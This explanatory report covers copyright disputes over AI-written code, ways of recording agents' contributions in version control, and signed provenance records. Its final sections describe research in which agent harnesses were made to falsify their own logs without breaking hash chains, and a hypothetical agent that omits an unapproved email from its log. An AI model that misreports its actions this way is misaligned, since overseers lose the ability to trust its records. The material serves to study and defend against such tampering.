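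Even a well-pleaded claim over the removal of copyright management information (CMI) could fail if courts treat training as fair use. In *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), a case brought by authors, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California reasoned that fair use is not infringement, so removing CMI for a fair use does not help or hide any infringement. Bersh cites a 2015 New Jersey decision that reached the opposite conclusion on fair use. The day after the Ninth Circuit ruled in *Doe v. GitHub*, Anthropic cited the ruling against music publishers who accuse the company of removing CMI from song lyrics, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026). The judge had not decided that claim by mid-October.

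Two contract claims remain in *Doe v. GitHub*. If the programmers win their claim over the open-source licences, a duty to give credit could rest on contract instead of the DMCA. GitHub and OpenAI will probably argue that they needed no licence to train on public code, and so never accepted the licences' conditions.

Giving accurate credit would be technically hard in any case. For most output, nobody can reliably identify the training examples behind it, and a credit line that a model writes itself is not evidence of the code's source. Albert Ziegler, a GitHub researcher whom Bersh cites, found that Copilot once began an empty file with the GPL, a text it had seen more than 700,000 times in training. The file had nothing to do with any GPL project, and the model had produced the text that most often appears at the top of a file.

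### Licences on code that nobody owns

Open-source projects also face the opposite problem, that their own licences may not work once agents write part of the code. FSFE's *Copyrightability of LLM-generated code* (2026), an article from the Free Software Foundation Europe, takes the strict view that wholly generated code is in the public domain, so nobody has the right to put licence terms on it, including copyleft. In *SCOTUS Declines to Hear LLM-Backed AI Case Regarding Copyright*, Kühn (2026) told developers not to panic. Writing for the Software Freedom Conservancy, an American nonprofit that supports and enforces copyleft, he expected "no serious implications" for free software from *Thaler*, the ruling that a machine cannot be an author.

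The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different code. Kühn has in mind a developer who starts from a large existing codebase, prompts an agent for changes, and then creatively reworks the result into a patch. FSFE's strict rule applies to code with no human contribution, and FSFE accepts that partly generated work may qualify for copyright. It cites a 2024 survey in which most EU governments said copyright could cover such work if the human input was significant.

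If a router maker puts a 10,000-line GPL program into a closed product, it needs the GPL's permission even if an agent wrote 40% of the lines and they were accepted unchanged. People own the other 6,000 lines, and the GPL's terms apply to the program as a whole. Kühn's optimism is justified in this case because the router maker must publish the source code of its version, including the agent's lines.

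Suppose a competitor takes only a self-contained 1,500-line file converter from the agent's 4,000 lines. No one owns the converter, so the competitor needs no permission and can keep its improvements secret. The project would find it hard to enforce its licence as a contract, as it might try to do, against someone who copied a file without agreeing to anything. FSFE's reading is right for this case.

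The effect of the 40% depends on where those lines are. If they are small edits scattered through human-written functions, hardly anyone can extract them without taking protected code as well. If they form whole modules, others can reuse those modules without following the copyleft terms. Projects under permissive licences lose less, since the MIT licence requires little beyond a notice.

Kühn's argument is weakest at its last step, the creative rework. Sasha Levin only reviewed and tested his model-written kernel patch, without reworking it. Checking someone else's work does not normally make a person its author, so a project that accepts many such patches accumulates code that copyleft may not protect. The project's share of human-written code also shrinks whenever an agent rewrites an old file.

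### The chardet rewrite

In March 2026 a dispute over the Python library chardet raised the question of whether an agent can rewrite a program so thoroughly that the old licence no longer applies. Chardet guesses which character encoding a text file uses. Mark Pilgrim released it in 2006 under the LGPL, which later kept it out of Python's standard library. Dan Blanchard, the maintainer since 2012, had Claude rewrite it in five days and released version 7.0.0 under the MIT licence. Pilgrim objected that the maintainers had no right to change the licence. He argued that they knew the old code well, and that adding "a fancy code generator" gave them no extra rights, Corbet reports in *The relicensing of chardet* (2026).

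Pilgrim was contrasting the rewrite with a clean-room implementation, in which one team studies a program and writes a specification, and a second team that has never seen the code builds a new program from that specification. A clean room is a way to prove that nobody copied the code, but copyright law does not require one. Someone who has read the original infringes only by copying its protected expression.

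Blanchard published an unusually detailed defence based on the stored transcripts of the Claude sessions. He had started in an empty repository and told Claude not to use LGPL code. On the first day, he blocked a subagent (a helper that Claude had started) when it tried to look through the old code. Two days later, subagents working on compatibility read all of a 567-line file from version 6.0.0, which Blanchard calls exactly the exposure he had tried to avoid. But he had already committed the new detection engine, and Git attributes 510 of the file's lines to him and 32 to Pilgrim. Claude also read a few other old files on his instructions, nearly all of them his own work.

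Blanchard then ran JPlag, a plagiarism detector that ignores formatting and variable names. It found an average similarity of 0.04% between chardet 6.0.0 and 7.0.0, and a maximum of 1.30%. The low average is weak evidence, because Blanchard's table shows an average of only 3.30% between 5.2.0 and 6.0.0, which share an architecture. The maximum is more convincing, because it was 80.05% for that earlier pair. Corbet doubts that such scores can settle whether 7.0.0 is a derived work, since a translation of chardet into Lisp would also score low and most people would still call it one. Blanchard's better argument is that the design changed from many detectors running in parallel to a sequence of twelve stages.

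The transcripts cannot rule out influence from training. Claude's training data included chardet, and when Blanchard asked it to describe the old design from memory, it got most of the structure right and some details wrong. In a comment reposted by Simon Willison (2026), Richard Fontana, who co-wrote version 3 of the LGPL, saw no basis for requiring version 7.0.0 to use the LGPL. He noted that nobody had identified any protected expression from earlier versions in it. His view seems right on the published evidence, but only a lawsuit would settle the question, and Corbet thought one would be expensive and uncertain for Pilgrim.

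Blanchard's defence is that using Claude kept his memory of the old code from shaping the new code. But the more of the implementation choices Claude made, the weaker his claim to be the author, and the less there is for the MIT licence to cover. Git nevertheless attributes all 3,931 lines to him. He may not mind a weaker licence, because he wanted fewer restrictions on chardet, but it would be a problem for a developer who used the same method to move a program to the GPL.

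### Which records the rules reward

US law currently gives AI companies little reason to record which human code contributed to an output. Keeping such records would be difficult, and after *Doe v. GitHub*, section 1202 does not require a tool to display a credit merely because its output resembles someone's code. Detailed records of how a company removed licence headers from training data could also help a plaintiff who properly pleads a claim based on training.

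Like companies that register copyright, copyleft projects have an incentive to document the human work and not the agent's, because only people who own copyright in some of the code can enforce the licence. Their commit history is also usually public, so marking commits as AI-written would show competitors which files they might take without obeying the GPL.

Records of inputs are useful mainly to someone who expects to be accused of copying a particular program. Blanchard could use them to show which old files Claude had opened during the rewrite, but not whether any new lines came from the copy of chardet in Claude's training data.

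## How AI contributions are recorded in version control

A project that wants its Git history to show an agent's part in a change has to add that information itself. It can put a line in the commit message, ask the contributor for a statement, or keep a map of which lines of code came from which tool. The map is the most detailed of these records, but it also breaks most easily.

Suppose Lena, a developer, adds a 120-line file, `export.py`, that turns a shop's orders into a spreadsheet. A coding agent, Claude, wrote lines 1 to 90. Lena then edited lines 41 to 60 and wrote lines 91 to 120. That leaves 70 lines as Claude wrote them, 20 that both worked on, and 30 that Lena wrote alone.

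### Trailers

The `Co-authored-by` trailer became common as a way for two people who had worked on a commit together to share the credit. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, adds one for Claude by default:

```
Co-authored-by: Claude <noreply@anthropic.com>
```

The format holds only a name and an email address. On Lena's commit, it shows that Claude took part, but not whether Claude wrote one line or all 120. Lena can also delete the entry before she saves the commit, and nobody reading the history could tell.

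In 2026 the Linux kernel developers adopted a different trailer, `Assisted-by`, which leaves authorship with the person. The original instructions, in the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, asked for the agent's name and model version, followed by any specialised analysis tools. Lena's commit message would end like this:

```
Assisted-by: Claude:claude-opus-4-6
Signed-off-by: Lena Ortiz <lena@example.org>
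```

Lena certifies in the second line that she has the right to contribute the code, and she takes responsibility for it. The kernel's rules forbid AI agents from adding that line.

Neither trailer shows what each contributor did. *checkpatch* (Bommarito, 2026) proposed a patch that would make the kernel's patch-checking script accept the new tag. The patch's message has two `Assisted-by` lines, one for Claude and one for OpenAI's Codex. The patch adds six lines and removes two, and a reader cannot tell which agent wrote any of them.

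The kernel's tag lost its detail within months. On 1 July 2026 the kernel developer Christian Brauner proposed cutting it to `Assisted-by: LLM`. He argued in his patch, *coding-assistants* (2026), that model names advertise proprietary companies and add little or no useful information. Corbet recalled that developers had wanted the model's name for searches like those they discussed in 2025, for copyright problems and for recurring security flaws. He would not guess whether either search would ever prove useful, and the kernel adopted the shorter tag. Contributors still had to label their work, but the labels no longer supported either search, which had been their main use.

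Jeff Layton, another kernel developer, proposed dropping the tag because people followed the rule unevenly and nobody had decided what the data was for. In October Sasha Levin, whose model-written patch had started the debate in 2025, made a similar proposal. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that only about 10% of the commits in the coming release carried the tag, and that some contributors had never heard of the rule while others ignored it on purpose. By early November the kernel documentation had no section on attribution.

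Maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch. According to a report quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), they suggested explaining this in the cover letter, the email that introduces a series of patches. This helps reviewers, as Jakub Kicinski wanted in 2025, but Git does not store the email. LPAR, a critical blog, complains that it will be hard to tell whether AI-written code introduced a defect. That seems right for anyone who has only the Git history.

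Trailers also depend on commits staying as they are. Suppose Lena had saved her work as three commits: the agent's 90 lines with a trailer, then her edits, then her own 30 lines. Git's built-in `git blame` command, which finds the last commit to touch each line, would then separate the agent's 70 untouched lines from the other 50. But many projects squash a pull request when they merge it, which combines its commits into one. Git's "fixup" option keeps only the first commit's message, so the trailer survives only if the agent's commit came first. The "squash" option joins the messages, but Git looks for trailers only at the end of a message and treats one in the middle as ordinary text. A trailer that survives now covers all 120 lines. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises teams to test whether their records survive the ordinary merge path, because losing them there leaves a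 "confident but incomplete history".

### Statements and graded labels

Many projects ask for a sentence in the pull request instead. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) found rules on AI in 118 of 1,000 popular GitHub projects, 60 of which required disclosure. The terminal program Ghostty asks for the name of the tool and the extent of its help. Others set a threshold without defining it. Docusaurus asks about a "significant portion" of the code, Julia about "substantial contributions", and Oh My Zsh about tools used "meaningfully". Lena's commit would meet any of these thresholds, but a contributor who took 15 of 120 lines from an agent would have to guess whether to disclose it.

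A statement on the hosting site can include detail that a commit trailer can't, such as "Claude wrote the export code and I reworked the date handling", but a copy of the repository does not include the statement.

Graded labels use fixed levels, such as fully, mostly or partly AI-written, which makes the statement easier to count. Lena's commit is 75% AI-written if her 20 edited lines count as the agent's, and 58% if they do not. If "mostly" starts at two-thirds, the commit gets that label only when those lines count as the agent's.

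Kernel developers also discussed labeling AI contributions by task, which requires no arithmetic. One suggestion, which Brauner quoted in a reply, was to add a comment after the tag, with levels from "translate commit message" to "everything and I have no clue what any in here does". Brauner preferred to drop the kernel-wide rule and let each subsystem set its own. Mauro Carvalho Chehab quoted Konstantin Ryabitsev, who had found it easy to teach an agent to write `Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]`.

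Task labels can record AI help that produces no lines of code. If Claude had proposed the whole design of the export and Lena had typed it in, AI's share by line count would be zero, but Ryabitsev's label would still list "design". However, the agent describes its own session, so its label can't cover what Lena changed afterward.

### Agent Trace

Line-level formats are meant to record which lines came from people and which from AI. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) defines a common format for such records. The maker of the Cursor code editor published it in January as version 0.1.0 and a request for comments. Each record must have a version, an identifier, a time and a list of files. For each file, it lists the conversations that contributed code and the line ranges each one produced. The entry for a conversation can include a link to its log, a contributor type and the model's exact name. The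 four contributor types are "human", "ai", "mixed" (human-edited AI output or AI-edited human code) and "unknown".

The best possible record of Lena's commit would look roughly like this, with the identifiers shortened:

```
{
  "version": "0.1.0",
  "id": "550e8400...",
  "timestamp": "2026-11-02T10:15:00Z",
  "vcs": { "type": "git", "revision": "3f7a2b1..." },
  "files": [{
    "path": "export.py",
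    "conversations": [{
      "contributor": { "type": "ai",
                       "model_id": "anthropic/claude-opus-4-8" },
      "ranges": [
        { "start_line": 1,  "end_line": 40 },
        { "start_line": 41, "end_line": 60,
          "contributor": { "type": "mixed" } },
        { "start_line": 61, "end_line": 90 }
      ]
    }]
  }]
}
```

Lines 91 to 120 do not appear because no conversation produced them, though a tool could add an entry that marks them as human.

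To look up a line later, a program runs blame to find the commit that last touched it, finds the record for that commit, and checks which range contains the line. The range's line numbers refer to the file's version in that commit, so the program must use the line's number in that version, which blame can supply.

The specification makes the commit field optional, so a valid record can list line numbers without showing which version of the file they refer to. It does not define where to store records or what should happen to them when a developer rebases (replays commits on top of newer ones). Its sample record includes a "confidence" of 0.95 with no explanation of how to calculate it. The examples would fail the format's own schema because they give the version as 0.1.0, while the schema expects two numbers, such as 1.0. The specification explicitly excludes legal ownership and the influence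 of training data, so a record cannot settle the copyright and licence questions, though it can supply evidence on copyright.

In practice the agent writes the record through a hook, a small program that runs automatically after each edit. *Tracing the Lineage of AI Code with Agent Trace × Jujutsu* (2026), published by the Japanese cloud company Classmethod, describes how one of its developers tried this with Claude Code. In one test the agent wrote six lines and the developer added a function below them. The record still pointed to the right six lines because the new function hadn't moved them. The developer warns that inserting code in the middle would have shifted the lines and made the record wrong.

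Lena's commit has the same weakness. The hook fires when Claude saves lines 1 to 90 and marks them all as AI. Her edits don't trigger the hook, so the "mixed" range never appears. If she had put her 30 lines at the top of the file instead of the bottom, the record would mark her 30 lines as AI and miss Claude's last 30.

Timing causes another error in Git. The hook runs before Lena's commit exists, so Cursor's sample program records the current commit, which is the one before hers. Anyone who looked up her commit would find no record. Classmethod avoided this by using Jujutsu, a newer version-control system that gives a change a permanent identifier as soon as work on it begins.

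### Git AI

Git AI, an open-source extension to Git that is now part of OpenAI, waits for the commit. Its documentation describes a checkpoint after every edit or shell command by an agent. Each checkpoint compares the files with the previous checkpoint and marks the differences as AI- or human-authored. If Lena edits the file between agent runs, the tool marks her lines as human. When she commits, it combines the checkpoints into one Git note, a text that Git attaches to a commit without changing the commit itself. For her file the note would contain something like this:

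```
export.py
  session_1 1-40,61-90
```

The details of the session appear below that, including the agent, the model, the person and a link to the full log. Git AI would therefore attribute 70 lines to the agent and 50 to Lena.

Notes have practical drawbacks. Git does not copy them to other copies of a repository by default, and it attaches them to a commit's identifier, which changes whenever somebody rebases or amends the commit. A setup guide, *using git notes for ai context*, lists the settings that make plain Git copy them. Git AI does the copying itself. According to its version 1.0 announcement, after a rebase it replays the new commits in order and matches their lines to the attributions from the old ones. After a squash it merges the old notes into one, so the three-commit version of Lena's work would keep its split.

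### Lines with two authors

Two tools can label the same commit differently without either malfunctioning, as Lena's 20 edited lines show. Agent Trace has the label "mixed" for these lines but sets no threshold for how much editing qualifies, so the result depends on the tool that writes the record. Read literally, the definition covers a line in which Lena changed one comma. The label also doesn't distinguish human-edited AI output from AI-edited human code, which US copyright law treats differently.

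*Tracybot* (Albu, Rosa and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from the University of Gothenburg that scores the similarity between the old and new versions of each edited block. If the score is above 0.75, the tool keeps the AI attribution. Below that, it attributes the block to a human. The score is BLEU, a metric developed to grade machine translation. It takes the share of single words in the new text that also occur in the old one, does the same for runs of two, three and four words, multiplies the four shares and takes the fourth root.

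Suppose Lena replaces one word in the middle of a 20-word block. The shares are 19/20, 17/19, 15/18 and 13/17, the score is about 0.86, and the block still counts as AI. If she instead renames a variable that appears twice, well apart, the shares are 18/20, 15/19, 12/18 and 9/17, the score falls to about 0.71, and the block counts as hers. Albu and colleagues intend renaming to leave the attribution alone, and in a long block it would, but in a short one two changed words are enough to alter it.

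A third method gives each line an AI share between zero and one instead of classifying it as AI-written or human-written. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (2026) describes a system that does this by logging the origin of each changed byte while programmers work. If Lena replaced a quarter of the characters in each of her 20 lines, those lines would count as 15 AI lines, and the file would have 85 AI lines out of 120.

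Git AI therefore attributes 70 lines of the same commit to the agent, Tracybot attributes up to 90, and a count by bytes gives 85. None of these figures is wrong, but a company that switched tools could see its measured AI share jump with no change in how its people worked.

Tracybot saves hidden snapshots of the files before and after each agent edit and links them to the commit, so anyone who distrusts the 0.75 threshold can later apply another. A format that stores only the resulting line ranges does not allow this. The snapshots need extra storage, which some people in the Gothenburg team's survey worried about for large repositories.

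### Autocompletion, pasted code and subagents

Lena might have written some of her 30 lines by pressing Tab to accept suggestions from a code-completion tool. The C++ system puts accepted completions in the same AI category as an agent's edits. agentdiff, a smaller open-source tool, also captures completions from Cursor and GitHub Copilot, while Tracybot tracks only agents. The tools now differ on the question Levin raised in 2025, whether completion requires disclosure.

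Pasted code is harder to record. If Lena had asked a chatbot in her web browser for those 30 lines and pasted them in, no hook would have fired. Tracybot does not attempt to detect such code. Git AI by design counts lines that change between agent runs as human, so its note would credit Lena with code she did not write. Agent Trace has the type "unknown" for code whose origin nobody can determine, but a tool that detects only new text in an editor would have no basis for applying it. Until somebody connects the chatbot to the editor, the record depends on Lena's honesty, just as a trailer does.

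Agents can also start other agents. Suppose one agent planned the export and a subagent running a cheaper model wrote it. Agent Trace lets a range override the contributor given for the whole conversation, and gives such handoffs as an example, but each range still has only one contributor and one model. A record that lists the cheaper model would mislead somebody searching for code that resulted from a bad plan. Git AI collects the subagents' logs and links them to the session that started them, so the information is available as long as somebody keeps the logs.

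Lines that no model wrote can also be attributed to AI. Git AI's *Changelog* gives the example of an agent that runs a command to generate a database migration, a file of instructions for changing a database's structure. Git AI attributes the file to the agent, although an ordinary program produced the text. Cursor's specification does the same for code produced by scripts that an agent writes. This makes sense for assigning responsibility, since the agent chose to run the command, but less sense when searching for one model's characteristic mistakes.

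### What survives when the code moves

Suppose Lena's file is in the project with correct records. A colleague then moves her main function to another file, a formatting program rewraps the code, and another team pastes it into its own repository.

| Record | Function moved to another file | Code reformatted | Text pasted into another repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trailer | Stays on the original commit | Stays on the original commit | Lost |
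| Pull-request statement | Stays on the hosting site | Stays on the hosting site | Lost |
| Agent Trace | Found only through a content hash | Hash no longer matches | Matches only for someone who has the record |
| Git AI | Lost in the 2025 version | Kept, according to its maker | Lost |

When a colleague moves a function to another file, the trailer remains in the original commit but is harder to find. Git blame follows renamed files, but for a moved function it normally points to the colleague's commit, which has no trailer. An extra option makes it search other files for copied lines. It can also skip a formatting commit if the user specifies which one.

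An Agent Trace record can store a content hash, a short code computed from the text, for each range of lines. If the lines move together, a program can recognise them by recomputing the hash at the new position. Any change inside the range produces a different hash, so if Claude wrote lines 1 to 40 and a formatter rewraps one of them, the match would break for all 40. The specification does not instruct programs to ignore spacing before computing the hash. Cursor's sample program did not write any hashes when Classmethod tried it in June 2026.

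On an earlier page from 2025, Git AI acknowledged that AI code lost its attribution when it was copied or when a developer renamed its file with Git's own command, and that formatting tools could cause AI lines to be recorded as human. On its current page, *Track AI code from prompt to production*, the company promises that attribution survives formatting. Its documentation still lists the rename command as a gap. The documentation also treats merges made through a hosting site's web page as a separate case, which matters because many projects merge that way.

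agentdiff gives each record its own identifier and stores it apart from the commit, so that squashing cannot delete it. The record may then survive with line numbers that no longer mean anything. Alssadi, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *TraceCoder*, propose a deeper fix, in which every snippet of code gets a permanent key that does not depend on its line number. When a snippet moves, the entry at its new position points back to the old key, and its history follows. They tested the idea on 30 small programming tasks, and it tracks changes that their own agent makes, which leaves out a colleague with an ordinary editor.

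Copying code into another repository leaves behind nearly all of its provenance records. The other team gets Claude's 70 lines without the commit message, Git note or statement. If the team takes the commit instead, as a kernel maintainer does when applying an emailed patch, it gets the trailer but normally not the Git note.

### Adoption and accuracy

Line-level recording was still at an early stage in late 2026. In April, Thoughtworks (2026), a technology consultancy, placed Agent Trace in the "Assess" category of its regular survey of new tools, noting support in the coding agents Cline and OpenCode and mentioning Git AI. In June, Classmethod found that the specification was still at version 0.1.0 and that there was no standard program for reading the records. Cursor sells its own line-level view to business customers. Nobody appears to have published a count of repositories that carry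 line-level records.

Existing tools store these records in different places. Git AI uses one set of Git notes, whogitit uses another, agentdiff and Tracybot each have their own hidden area of the repository, and Cursor's sample program writes a local file. tracevault_core includes code specifically for reading Git AI's notes. An auditor who receives a copy of a repository would need to know which of these places to check and whether the copy includes them.

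There is little evidence of how accurate Git AI is. Its makers say that it gives the most accurate attribution possible, but their pages give no error rate. Its changelog records several faults. Copilot, Codex and Cursor each changed the names or format of their editing commands, and some of their edits went untracked without warning until Git AI was updated. Some teams lost attribution altogether under heavy load. In repositories that receive about a thousand commits an hour, notes from different developers collided and some never arrived. Most of these faults make AI's share of the code look smaller than it is.

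The closest thing to a measurement is an opinion survey by the Gothenburg team, which showed 24 people screenshots of five cases. In four of the cases, more than 83% agreed with Tracybot's attribution. Nineteen of the 24 had at most two years of professional experience, and none had used the tool. Participants thought a choice between human and agent was too crude for code that both had worked on. A proper test would record everything a group of programmers typed, pasted and accepted, and compare the tools' notes with that recording after the code had gone through ordinary merges.

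Some participants also warned that companies could use such records to monitor their developers. Git AI's product shows team leaders usage patterns and the return on AI spending, although only the person who ran a session can read its raw log. A developer who expects a manager to judge those figures has a reason to paste AI-written code from a browser window, where no hook is running.

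## Signed records and agent session logs

Anyone who can write to a repository can change its Git notes. Suppose the note on Lena's commit credits Claude with 70 of the 120 lines, and a colleague who wants the company to own more of the code changes the 70 to 10. The commit does not change, and the colleague can also rewrite the notes' history. A trailer is harder to change unnoticed. Git computes a commit's identifier from its files, its message and the commits before it, so editing a trailer after publication produces a new identifier that does not match other people's copies. This protects only the trailer's text and gives no evidence of who typed it.

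A signature supplies that evidence, but it doesn't show that the record is true. Showing that is the harder problem with coding agents, because the software that runs the agent usually also writes the record.

### How an attestation works

An attestation is a digitally signed statement about how somebody produced a piece of software. The usual format comes from in-toto, an open-source framework for recording the steps between source code and finished program. Each in-toto statement has a subject, which identifies what the statement is about, and a predicate, which contains the claims. In simplified form, a statement about Lena's commit might look like this:

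```
{
  "_type": "in-toto Statement v1",
  "subject": [{ "digest": { "gitCommit": "3f7a2b1..." } }],
  "predicateType": "agentic-process/v0.1",
  "predicate": {
    "owner": "lena@example.org",
    "model": "anthropic/claude-opus-4-8",
    "sessionLog": { "sha256": "9c41e0..." }
  }
}
```

The digests are hashes, like those an Agent Trace record can store for ranges of lines. If anyone changes one character of the session log, its digest no longer matches the one in the statement.

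To sign the statement, a program combines it with a private key, a secret number that only the signer should have. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signature was made with that private key for that exact text. A standard envelope called DSSE holds the statement and its signature together.

A program that verifies the attestation checks that the signature matches the text, that the signer is trusted to make this kind of statement, that the subject matches the commit the program is about to use, and that the claims meet its rules. Without the check on the signer, an attacker could write a false statement and sign it with another key. The check on the subject prevents someone from attaching the record of a carefully reviewed commit to a different one.

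### Sigstore and SLSA

People lose private keys, and attackers steal them. Sigstore, a free signing service, avoids long-lived keys by tying a key that works for only a few minutes to an identity the signer already has, such as an email account. It also records the signature in Rekor, a public log from which nobody can remove an entry without being detected, and the entry shows that the signature was made while the key was valid.

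SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry framework that sets out, in increasingly strict levels, what a software producer should be able to prove. Its original track covers the build, the step that turns source code into an installable program. A build attestation names the source and the build system but doesn't cover how the code was written. The current version, 1.2, came out in November 2025 and added a Source Track for how code gets into a repository (SLSA, 2025).

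SLSA's *Source* specification has four levels. Level 1 requires version control. At level 2, the hosting platform preserves the history and issues an attestation for each new version of a protected branch, recording who changed it and when. Level 3 adds evidence that the organisation's own rules, such as mandatory tests, applied continuously. Level 4 requires two authorised people to agree to every change.

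The platform issues these attestations, so neither the developer nor the agent can write them. But a platform identifies only accounts, so if Claude pushes code with Lena's credentials, the attestation names Lena. SLSA lets each platform choose the format of its source attestations and does not require them to name a model.

Level 4 may even encourage companies to run agents under people's accounts, because only humans count as the two authorised people. If Lena uploads Claude's code as her own, one colleague's approval is enough, but if Claude uploads it from its own account, two people have to review it. An organisation may exempt a "trusted robot" from review, which SLSA defines as automation whose identity and code no single person can influence, such as a bot that updates dependencies. A coding agent that acts on one developer's prompt would hardly qualify.

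These details may not matter yet for most projects. *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (2026) cites an earlier check of 30 projects in supercomputing and quantum computing, which found that two published signed releases and one published an attestation. That sample is small and covers only a narrow part of research software.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with a particular key signed a particular text and that the text has not changed since, but that person may have stolen the key.

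A valid signature does not prove that the signed text is true or complete. If Lena had pasted her 30 lines from a chatbot, a signed record crediting her with them would still verify. So would a record that left out an agent she had run with recording switched off. If somebody deletes the whole attestation, there is no signature left to fail verification.

The signer is also often a program. In Kainan and Hershman's sample record for the order limiter, the recording tool signs the statement, so the signature shows only that the tool listed Ada as the reviewer. To show that Ada approved the code, the record would need a signature made with her own key or an approval logged by the hosting platform.

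A true claim can also go out of date. For example, the claim that all tests pass may become false when somebody changes a function the tested code depends on. *Assay* (Tiwari, Vass and Singh, 2026) ties each claim to a hash of the code it covers and everything that code depends on, so a change to any of it marks the claim as stale.

### Agentic Process Evidence

Kainan and Hershman's design, Agentic Process Evidence, uses the in-toto format to connect a commit with the agent sessions that produced it. While Ada's agent works on the limiter, a recorder writes one log per session. Each log has an identifier, the name and version of the harness (the program that runs the model and carries out its tool calls) and a timestamped list of events. The events include Ada's prompts, the model's reasoning and replies, and each tool call with its arguments and result. The recorder can collect these through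 hooks, read them from the harness's own transcript, or capture them as a proxy between the agent and the services it calls.

No commit exists when the first session starts, so the recorder groups the sessions under a temporary identifier, such as the name of the feature branch. Once Ada commits, the recorder uploads the three logs to a registry and signs a statement whose subject is the commit. The statement gives the location and digest of each log. Squashing or rebasing would break this link, so Kainan and Hershman recommend recording only the commit that reaches the main branch.

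Before the code is merged or deployed, a separate program, the gate, fetches the statement. It checks the signature against a list of authorised signers, confirms that the statement's subject matches the commit being checked, and recomputes the digest of every log. Then it applies the company's rules, such as requiring the statement to name an owner and an approved model. It can also have a language model check the logs against rules written in prose, such as architecture guidelines, and sign a separate statement of the results. If the evidence is missing or fails a check, the gate blocks the change. GitHub treats a skipped required check as passed, so the gate must report a failure when it finds no evidence.

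The registry would also support searches in the other direction, from a model or tool to every session that used it and then to the commits. The kernel's trailer stopped supporting such searches when it was shortened to `Assisted-by: LLM`.

This proposal comes from a vendor, JFrog, which sells the registry product that the sample records point to as the place to store the logs. The paper reports no results from operation, so there is no evidence yet of how many sessions the recorder would miss or how many legitimate changes the gate would block.

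### A public ledger instead of a company registry

In JFrog's design, the company whose code is under review can also control the registry, so an outsider would have to trust it not to delete an unfavorable statement. *EVM-Anchored Provenance for AI-Assisted Code Evolution* (Santos, 2026) describes a university-built alternative that puts the evidence beyond the company's control. For each step of AI-assisted work, a server on the developer's computer saves the prompt and the resulting change to IPFS, a public file-sharing network. It then records a hash of the prompt and change, with a pointer to the saved file, on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can rewrite. Anyone can later check that a record existed by a certain time and that nobody has altered or reordered the records, and can see which key submitted each one.

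The cost looks low. Santos estimates $18 to $35 per 10,000 steps, based on a simulation with 50 synthetic changes. The estimate depends on the network's fees, and the last of 14 live entries on a test network came to about 30 cents. Santos recommends Sigstore's log or a similar free service to anyone who needs only a timestamp.

The two designs differ in whom an outsider has to trust once a record exists. JFrog's design lets a company control who can read its logs, and it can stop a release. Santos's design prevents quiet deletion, but makes the prompts and code public unless the developer encrypts them. Neither prevents false entries. Santos acknowledges that an operator can invent a prompt and a change before submitting them, and that the ledger would then preserve them.

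### When the agent's software keeps the record

Many proposed logs use a hash chain. Each entry's hash covers the entry and the hash before it:

```
hash(n) = SHA-256( hash(n-1) + entry(n) )
```

Editing entry 5 of a hash-chained log changes its hash and every hash after it. But if the last three entries are cut off, the rest still verifies because every remaining link is intact. An event that was never logged leaves no gap in the chain. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a recorder of this kind, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

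In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found that the harness was the only writer of the record in every one. They then added a hash chain to the log of aider, an open-source coding agent, and made aider falsify the log as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in 14 others it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

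Records can also lose content without tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts only one tool call per reply. When a model sent several, the harness rejected them, prompted the model again, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. Rejections for this reason or for invalid arguments left gaps in the records of 19 of 28 unmodified runs with one model.

Careful reading does not reliably detect altered records. Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records and mixed the altered copies with the originals. The best of three AI models at telling them apart flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the clean ones. Groups of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% and 10%. In 91% of runs, the same AI model could name the fault the agent had been working on, so a log can help people understand a session even when nobody can verify it.

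Completeness checks on the record itself have the same limit. *AuditCoder* (Huang, Zhou and Lyu, 2026) presents a code generator that builds its own unsigned record, linking each planned part of a program to its code and test results. In an audit of 200 tasks, an average of 97.25% of the entries for the smallest parts had all the required fields filled. That does not show that the entries are accurate.

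*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that better signatures cannot reveal actions missing from a log. Suppose a company claims that a person approved every email its agent sent in March. In one version of March, the claim is true. In another, the agent also sent one unapproved email and left it out of its log. The log is identical in both versions, so no method that reads only the log can safely confirm the claim. Signatures and hash chains don't change this, because they cover the same entries in both versions. A mail server's own list of messages would show the difference. Zhao therefore recommends a second record for every important type of action, written by something the agent and its operators do not control.

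### Recording from outside

Dai and colleagues tested such a second record. They ran the agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that kept its own ledger of the messages between harness and model and of the processes the harness started. They then compared the ledger with the harness's log in both directions to find events the log had omitted or invented. On runs with a model not used to develop the method, the comparison caught 64 of 66 altered records and flagged none of the 84 unaltered ones. The researchers made the alterations themselves, so the result may not carry over to an attacker who knows about the ledger.

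Some independent records of coding agents' work already exist. The hosting platform records merges, and the model's provider may keep a copy of each call. In the same runs, the provider's stored copies matched the sandbox ledger byte for byte. Neither source records what Lena typed between the agent's edits, so an outside ledger could confirm what Claude sent but not how much of it she kept.

The record also needs to be stored where the agent cannot alter it. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents write to a simple log file that a malicious tool or add-on can overwrite. Append-only storage prevents this by accepting new entries but no changes to old ones. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) reports that a cybersecurity centre at the US standards agency NIST has called for logs that agent systems cannot tamper with. Kainan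 and Hershman keep the logs and the signing key where the agent cannot access them.

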